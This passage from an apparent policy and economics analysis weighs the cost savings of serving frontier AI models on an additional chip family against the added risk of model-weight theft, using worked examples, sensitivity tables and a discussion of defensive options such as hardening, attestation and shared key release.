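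Monitoring is a more practical place for diversity. Littlewood and Strigini show how to judge two intrusion detection systems, programs that look for signs of an attack, when either can raise the alarm. If the first misses a share Q_A of attacks and the second a share Q_B, then:

chance that both miss an attack = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to fool both detectors, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose half of all attacks use stolen accounts and half use software flaws, and each detector misses 10% of attacks overall. In the table, detector A misses 2% of the account attacks and 18% of the software attacks.

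| Detector B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% of both kinds | 1% |
| 2% of account attacks, 18% of software attacks | 1.64% |
| 18% of account attacks, 2% of software attacks | 0.36% |

The three versions of detector B work equally well alone, but the third is more than four times as effective as the second when combined with A. A developer should therefore choose detectors with different weaknesses, which it can do whether it uses one chip family or four.

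A single product can also be made diverse. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft decided to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, and that Geer felt "total vindication". With such methods, an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next because the program is arranged differently in memory. An attacker with thousands of servers to try may eventually guess correctly on one, but wrong guesses tend to crash programs, which an alert developer will notice. A developer could get some of the benefits of diversity this way without adding a toolchain or an operator.

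### The record of actual thefts

As of late 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights through a serving stack. The closest cases involve smaller companies and other kinds of data. In the first Fireworks breach, attackers in some cases reached customers' partly built AI models, according to UNN. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reported that attackers had stolen users' prompts from three companies that run AI models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies, removed 125 of their services from its list of services that promise to keep no data.

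These cases show that attackers get into the machines and companies that serve models. They are weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because many of the models on such machines are free to download. Notion, one of the affected Fireworks customers, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, according to Greig.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that frontier developers are safe. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft, and a government that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep it secret. A developer that did notice might also keep it secret, although a listed company would take a legal risk by hiding such an important event from investors.

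Even if every theft became public, the record would be too short to settle the question. Suppose five developers have each served a valuable model for three years, or 15 years in total. The chance of seeing no theft would be 64% at the one-stack risk of 2.98% a year, and 40% at the four-stack risk of 5.86%. A clean record would therefore be only slightly better evidence for the lower risk than for the higher one. Even a risk of 18% a year would produce no theft in about one case out of 20.

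Attackers may also have had easier options. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six AI companies in China had used large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It produces an imitation rather than the original model, but it requires only access to the service, so the number of stacks doesn't affect it.

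Criminals who only want to use a model can steal a customer's access instead of the weights. Google's security researchers call this "LLMJacking". Greig reports that they have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and that some groups resell the access. A criminal group with stolen weights would still have to find the chips to run them. As developers get better at blocking distillation and stolen accounts, stealing the weights may become more attractive, so the scarcity of past thefts is a poor guide to the years when most of the new stacks will be running.

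## Whether the savings justify another stack

A developer that is considering another chip family can compare the yearly saving with the yearly cost of running and protecting the new stack, including the added risk of theft. The new family pays for itself if

serving spend moved × share saved > engineering and hardening cost + lost performance from protections + (added theft probability × loss from theft)

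The serving spend moved is what the developer now pays to serve the requests it would move to the new chips. Hardening means removing weaknesses from the new stack and adding controls until it meets the developer's security standard. The added theft probability is the probability of theft with the new stack minus the probability without it, so it excludes dangers that exist either way, such as a spy who can copy the master checkpoint.

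### A worked example

Downing puts the cost of serving Anthropic's customers at $2.38 billion for the first half of 2026, or at most 27% of the company's compute spending. Doubling this gives $4.76 billion a year. The other numbers in this example are assumptions.

Suppose Anthropic moves a quarter of this work, a portion that costs $1.19 billion a year, to a new chip family that does it for 30% less. That saves $357 million a year. Engineering and hardening cost $200 million a year, which covers 200 specialists at $500,000 each and $100 million for test machines and outside reviews. If the protections don't slow the chips down, Anthropic is left with $157 million a year.

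If a theft would cost Anthropic $15.7 billion, each percentage point added to the yearly risk of theft costs $157 million a year on average, which cancels the whole gain. A $15.7 billion loss is about 1% of Anthropic's value at the listing price, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* gives as around $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that revenue will be running at $80 billion a year at the end of October 2026, and the loss would be about a fifth of that.

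In most years no theft would occur, and Anthropic would keep the full $157 million. The average is a reasonable guide for a company that could survive the loss, but a developer that would go bankrupt after a theft should accept less risk than the formula allows.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how much added theft risk would cancel the gain.

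| Assumption changed | Yearly saving | Left after engineering and hardening | Added theft risk that cancels it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $357 million | $157 million | 1.0 |
| New chips save 23% | $275 million | $75 million | 0.48 |
| New chips save 40% | $476 million | $276 million | 1.8 |
| 10% of the work moves | $143 million | A loss of $57 million | None; it already loses money |
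| 50% of the work moves | $714 million | $514 million | 3.3 |
| Engineering and hardening cost $100 million | $357 million | $257 million | 1.6 |
| Engineering and hardening cost $300 million | $357 million | $57 million | 0.36 |
| Serving costs $10.5 billion a year | $788 million | $588 million | 3.7 |
| A theft costs $1.57 billion | $357 million | $157 million | 10 |
| A theft costs $157 billion | $357 million | $157 million | 0.1 |

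If every input were off by the same percentage, the error in the saving would matter most. A saving 10% below the estimate removes $36 million a year, while a 10% overrun in engineering and hardening costs $20 million. If the added risk of theft is one percentage point, a 10% larger theft loss costs $16 million.

A developer can measure the saving by running its own model on a few of the new chips, and its engineers can probably estimate their own costs to within a factor of two. But its estimates of the theft probability and the loss from theft could each be wrong by a factor of ten, and the formula multiplies them, so these two estimates determine the result in most cases.

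#### The added probability

Suppose Anthropic already has three stacks with the invented risks used earlier, 2% a year from shared flaws and 1% from the specific flaws of each stack. The cost of a fourth stack then depends on its own specific risk:

| Specific risk of the new stack | Added theft probability, in percentage points | Average yearly cost at $15.7 billion per theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | $15 million |
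| 1% | 0.95 | $149 million |
| 3% | 2.9 | $448 million |

With $157 million to spend, the first stack is worth buying, the second roughly breaks even and the third loses almost $300 million a year, although the chips and their price are the same in all three cases. Hardening the stack from 3% to 1% is worth about $299 million a year, more than the example allows for engineering and hardening together. A developer that cuts its security budget to make a new chip family look profitable could easily lose more than it saves.

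#### The loss from a theft

How much a theft costs the developer depends on who steals the model. A criminal group that sold cheap access could take customers away, whereas a government that kept the model for its own intelligence work might not take any. Either theft, if it became known, could lead to lawsuits and new regulation, and customers might wonder whether their data was safe.

Shareholders could lose far more than the company would lose in sales. If the news cut Anthropic's share price 10% below its listing value, they would lose $150 billion. At that scale of loss, raising the risk by about 0.1 percentage points would cancel the gain.

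The loss from a theft may also grow as models become more capable. Anthropic's amended prospectus includes a new warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A thief who stole a model capable of speeding up progress this much could use it to develop better ones. A developer that signs a seven-year contract for a new chip family should therefore estimate the loss from theft for the models it expects to serve in several years, rather than for its current ones.

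#### The size of the developer

The figure of $4.76 billion is already out of date. According to Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. If serving still accounted for 27% of that spending, it would cost about $10.5 billion a year at that rate. Engineering and hardening costs hardly depend on traffic, so another chip family becomes easier to justify as a developer grows.

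Smaller developers may save too little to justify another stack. If a developer moves a quarter of its work and saves 30% on that portion, it has to spend $2.67 billion a year on serving just to cover the $200 million for engineering and hardening, even if the new stack adds no theft risk. AI-written kernels could lower this threshold, to $667 million if engineering and hardening cost only $50 million. But the cost of writing kernels will probably fall faster than the cost of hardening, because someone still has to review the code and try to break into the stack.

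A chip family that a developer keeps mainly to bargain with has to pay for itself through discounts from the other suppliers. If Anthropic moves only 10% of its work, it loses $57 million before counting any theft risk. A 1.3% discount from the suppliers of the other 90% would make up for this. With one percentage point of added theft risk, the discount would have to be 5%.

### What the protections cost in speed

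Protections can slow the chips down, so the developer needs more chips for the same work. In the example, the moved work costs $833 million a year on the new chips. If the protections reduce their speed by 5%, the cost rises by $44 million. A slowdown of 16% uses up the $157 million in savings.

Confidential computing slows some steps more than others. The host sends the weights to the accelerators only when a group of machines starts up, so encrypting them mostly adds to startup time. During a request, the host and the accelerators exchange little more than the text. But accelerators that share a large model have to combine partial results many times for each token, and protecting these results requires encryption on every link between the chips.

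A developer should therefore measure the slowdown with its own model, spread over as many chips as it uses in service. A test with a small model on one card doesn't cover the links between chips, and it may exaggerate other delays because a small model spends more of its time exchanging data with the host. If the developer already uses similar protections on its other chip families, it should count only the difference in slowdown between those families and the new one.

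Reviewing kernels before signing them also delays improvements. Suppose engineers or AI agents make the new fleet 22% faster, as AMD's agent did for one service. This would cut the fleet's cost by 18%, or about $2.9 million a week, so a four-week review would cost about $12 million once. That is a small price if the review has a real chance of finding a kernel that leaks weights. But a developer that put every weekly change through such a review would fall far behind, so it should first test new kernels with random weights and submit only the best ones for review.

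### When chips are scarce

The example assumes that Anthropic could answer the same requests without the new chips. For much of 2026 it couldn't, because "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to its updated filing, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

A developer in this position can use a new family to serve customers it would otherwise turn away. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Downing. If it spends $1.19 billion on additional capacity and earns revenue at the same rate, it takes in $2.48 billion and has $1.29 billion left after paying for the capacity, which is 3.6 times the saving from moving existing work. After $200 million for engineering and hardening, an added theft risk of 6.9 percentage points would cancel the remaining gain.

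#### Why $2.08 may be the wrong number

The $2.08 is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, most of which goes to research and training. Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Other reasonable calculations give very different results:

| Calculation | Revenue per compute dollar | Revenue from another $1.19 billion of compute | Left after paying for the compute |
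|---|---|---|---|
| First-half revenue ÷ serving cost | $6.84 | $8.14 billion | $6.95 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue ÷ all compute | $2.08 | $2.48 billion | $1.29 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue ÷ all compute | $1.72 | $2.05 billion | $0.86 billion |
| Growth in revenue ÷ growth in compute cost, second to third quarter | $1.25 | $1.49 billion | $0.30 billion |

The highest figure might apply if many customers were waiting and Anthropic used all the new chips to serve them. But the customers with the most valuable work have probably bought access already, and no customer would pay without the research that produced the model.

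The lowest figure is closer to what an extra dollar of spending brought in, because it compares the growth in revenue with the growth in cost. At that rate, extra capacity would be worth slightly less than the $357 million price saving. But the third quarter was unusual because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, spent some money on models that would earn revenue only later, and lost about $600 million in revenue to its price cuts. The return on chips used to serve waiting customers is probably higher than $1.25, but the published accounts don't show how much higher.

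Serving customers also brings other costs. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, much of it in fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. This was about a fifth of revenue. If these costs take the same share of revenue from the additional customers, the $1.29 billion falls to about $800 million.

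#### What else the developer could buy

If Anthropic can rent more chips of a family it already uses, the new family is worth at most the difference in price. Suppose chips rented short-term cost 50% more than chips under a long contract. Capacity that costs $1.19 billion a year under the contract would then cost $1.79 billion short-term, so a new family that supplied it at the contract price would save $595 million a year. Revenue from customers doesn't count towards the savings, because Anthropic could earn it either way.

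The premium for short-term compute must have been substantial, though Anthropic has not published it. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and Rijo quotes it as attributing this mainly to short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for donations. The full revenue from a new chip family counts as a gain from adding it only if no chips of the existing families are available at a price customers would cover.

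#### When the shortage ends

The advantage may not last as long as the contract. Anthropic expects to buy more short-term compute soon, but many of its long contracts require it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in early 2026 that a company that buys too much would "go bankrupt" if growth came a year later than expected.

A developer with too many chips may still reduce its costs by removing the weights from one fleet. It would still pay for the chips, but it would no longer have to protect that stack and could use the machines for work that doesn't need secret weights. In the original example, a stack that adds one percentage point of theft risk costs $357 million a year in engineering, hardening and expected losses. If the chips do less than $357 million worth of work a year because the other fleets have room, the developer is better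 off without the stack.

A shortage therefore justifies opening a new stack more easily than keeping it. A developer should repeat the calculation when demand or supply changes and know in advance how to remove the weights and revoke the fleet's access to keys.

### Harm to other people

So far the loss from theft includes only the developer's losses, but a thief could also use the model to harm people with no connection to Anthropic or its customers. Anthropic's prospectus warns that people could use its models to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks, according to CBS News. That warning is about misuse in general, but misuse of a stolen copy is harder to stop because the developer can't close the thief's account.

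The developer would probably pay for only a small part of this harm. Victims would have to prove that the stolen model caused their loss and that the developer was at fault. Anthropic says the cost of a catastrophic incident could exceed its insurance coverage. In the worst cases, the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and the victims would bear the rest.

To include this harm, the last part of the test becomes

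added theft probability × (loss to the developer + harm to others)

If the harm to others were $50 billion, another invented figure, a theft would cost $65.7 billion in total. An added risk of 0.24 percentage points, rather than one full point, would then cancel the $157 million gain. If the new chips instead served waiting customers at $2.08 per dollar, the break-even risk would fall from 6.9 points to 1.7.

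Additional chips also give Anthropic's customers faster or cheaper service, which some may use for things worth far more to society than the price they pay. But the public gains less than Anthropic does, because some of those chips would otherwise have gone to other companies, and part of Anthropic's new revenue would come from those companies' customers.

The harm also depends on what a thief could have obtained without stealing. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so stealing a weaker model would give a criminal little new ability. A thief who took a model several months ahead of every public one could do much more damage, until public models caught up. The harm to others is therefore largest for a developer's newest and most capable models.

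Anthropic has a legal reason to consider this harm. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The law largely lets the directors decide how to balance these interests, so they could comply without calculating the risk from a new chip family. A regulator or insurer that wanted developers to consider the harm to others could ask for this calculation before they put weights on a new stack.

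### Ways to keep most of the benefit

A developer has options between serving every model on a new chip family and rejecting the family. It can reduce the probability of a theft, reduce what a thief would get, or make the new stack cheaper to protect.

#### Waiting until the new stack meets the standard

A developer can wait to load real weights until the new stack passes the same security tests as the others. Suppose the new stack has a specific risk of 3% a year at first, and three months of hardening would lower it to 1%. By waiting, Anthropic would give up $89 million of savings but avoid an expected theft loss of $112 million, so waiting is slightly better.

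The result changes if Anthropic needs the chips to serve waiting customers. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar, waiting three months costs $321 million, and the company would do better financially by starting at once. But if the calculation includes the invented $50 billion of harm to others, waiting avoids an expected loss of $469 million and is again the better choice. A developer short of chips is therefore the most likely to open a fleet too early, and outsiders have the most reason to want it to wait.

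The developer can shorten the wait by testing the stack with random weights before the main delivery arrives. None of the 2025 security frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describes a separate test that a chip family has to pass first.

#### Keeping the most capable models on fewer families

Serving only small models on the new family limits what a thief can get there. Suppose stealing the small models would cost Anthropic $1 billion instead of $15.7 billion. Even with a specific risk of 3%, the new stack would add only $29 million a year in expected losses, compared with $448 million if it also held the best model. If Anthropic got the full saving and spent $200 million on engineering and hardening, it would gain $128 million.

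Keeping the best model off the new chips may cost little in normal use. If that model accounts for 40% of serving spend, the developer can still move a quarter of all its work to the new chips by choosing from the other 60%. But if customers mostly want the best model, the new chips may stand idle while the other fleets are overloaded.

The developer has to make this decision for each set of weights rather than for each product. Sacra writes that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which only approved users can access, has the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.1. The two products have different safeguards. Limiting Mythos 5.1 to two chip families would therefore do little to protect the weights if Anthropic served Fable 5.1 on all four.

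Anthropic has not said that it restricts its most capable models to certain chip families, and its largest models ran on TPUs in 2025. According to Sacra, Google trains and serves its models on its own TPUs in its own data centres. That reduces its dependence on outside companies, but Google also has a commercial reason to use the chips it designs.

#### Starting with research

A developer can also use a new chip family for experiments with small models until its security staff know the stack. Anthropic would have plenty of such work, since at least $6.57 billion of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to work other than serving customers. Moving 9% of that work would shift as much spending as moving a quarter of the serving work.

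The experiments must use weights that are worth little to a thief, which rules out research on a finished model. Training is also harder to move between chip families than serving, and the saving might be less than 30%.

The developer also loses the ability to switch machines freely between research and serving, as Anthropic did with its Trainium2 chips in 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used older AMD chips before receiving the newer ones they had ordered in large numbers. This gave their engineers time to learn ROCm, but neither company has said that it kept valuable models off the older chips for security reasons.

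#### Demanding security features in the contract

Developers can ask for encrypted links, attestation and quick security updates before they sign a chip contract. A large customer may get features that a smaller one could not, and other customers may benefit once the chip designer has built them. With three stacks already in place, if these features halved the new stack's specific risk from 1% to 0.5%, the reduction would be worth about $75 million a year to Anthropic. It could therefore pay up to 9% more for the new chips.

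The cost of a delay also depends on when payment begins. In the example of a three-month delay, Anthropic loses $89 million in savings if it starts paying for the new chips only after they pass its security tests. If it pays from the day they arrive, the delay costs $298 million, because it pays for the old and new capacity at the same time. A clause that links payment to the tests would give the supplier a reason to help and reduce the developer's temptation to start using the chips early.

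The wider agreements often include conditions of this kind. Hindustan Times reports that Google has committed to invest another $20 billion in Anthropic, tied to performance targets. Amazon agreed to open up Trainium's instruction set, which shows that a developer can obtain technical concessions. It is not public whether Anthropic's purchase contracts include security requirements.

A strict contract leaves the developer with fewer suppliers, and a chip designer can't add hardware to a finished chip. When chips are scarce, the designer may sell to a less demanding customer instead. Developers with similar needs could agree on common technical requirements, but they would have to avoid coordinating prices or purchases in ways that break competition law.

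#### Sharing key release and monitoring

A developer can use one key-release system and one monitoring team for all its chip families. The new family then needs only its own attestation checks and some new alarms. Suppose this saves $30 million of the $200 million a year. The team could also connect suspicious activity on different fleets.

But an attacker who took over a shared key server could get the keys for every fleet. If the server failed, no fleet could start new machines, so the developer would lose some of the reliability it wanted from using several chip families. In the example with four stacks, raising the risk from shared flaws by 0.2 percentage points would cost about $30 million a year, as much as the developer saves. Splitting each key between two servers would reduce this risk but use up part of the saving.

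Companies already have some of the tools for this, such as attestation results that work across clouds. Anthropic has not said whether it runs one key-release system for all its chip families.
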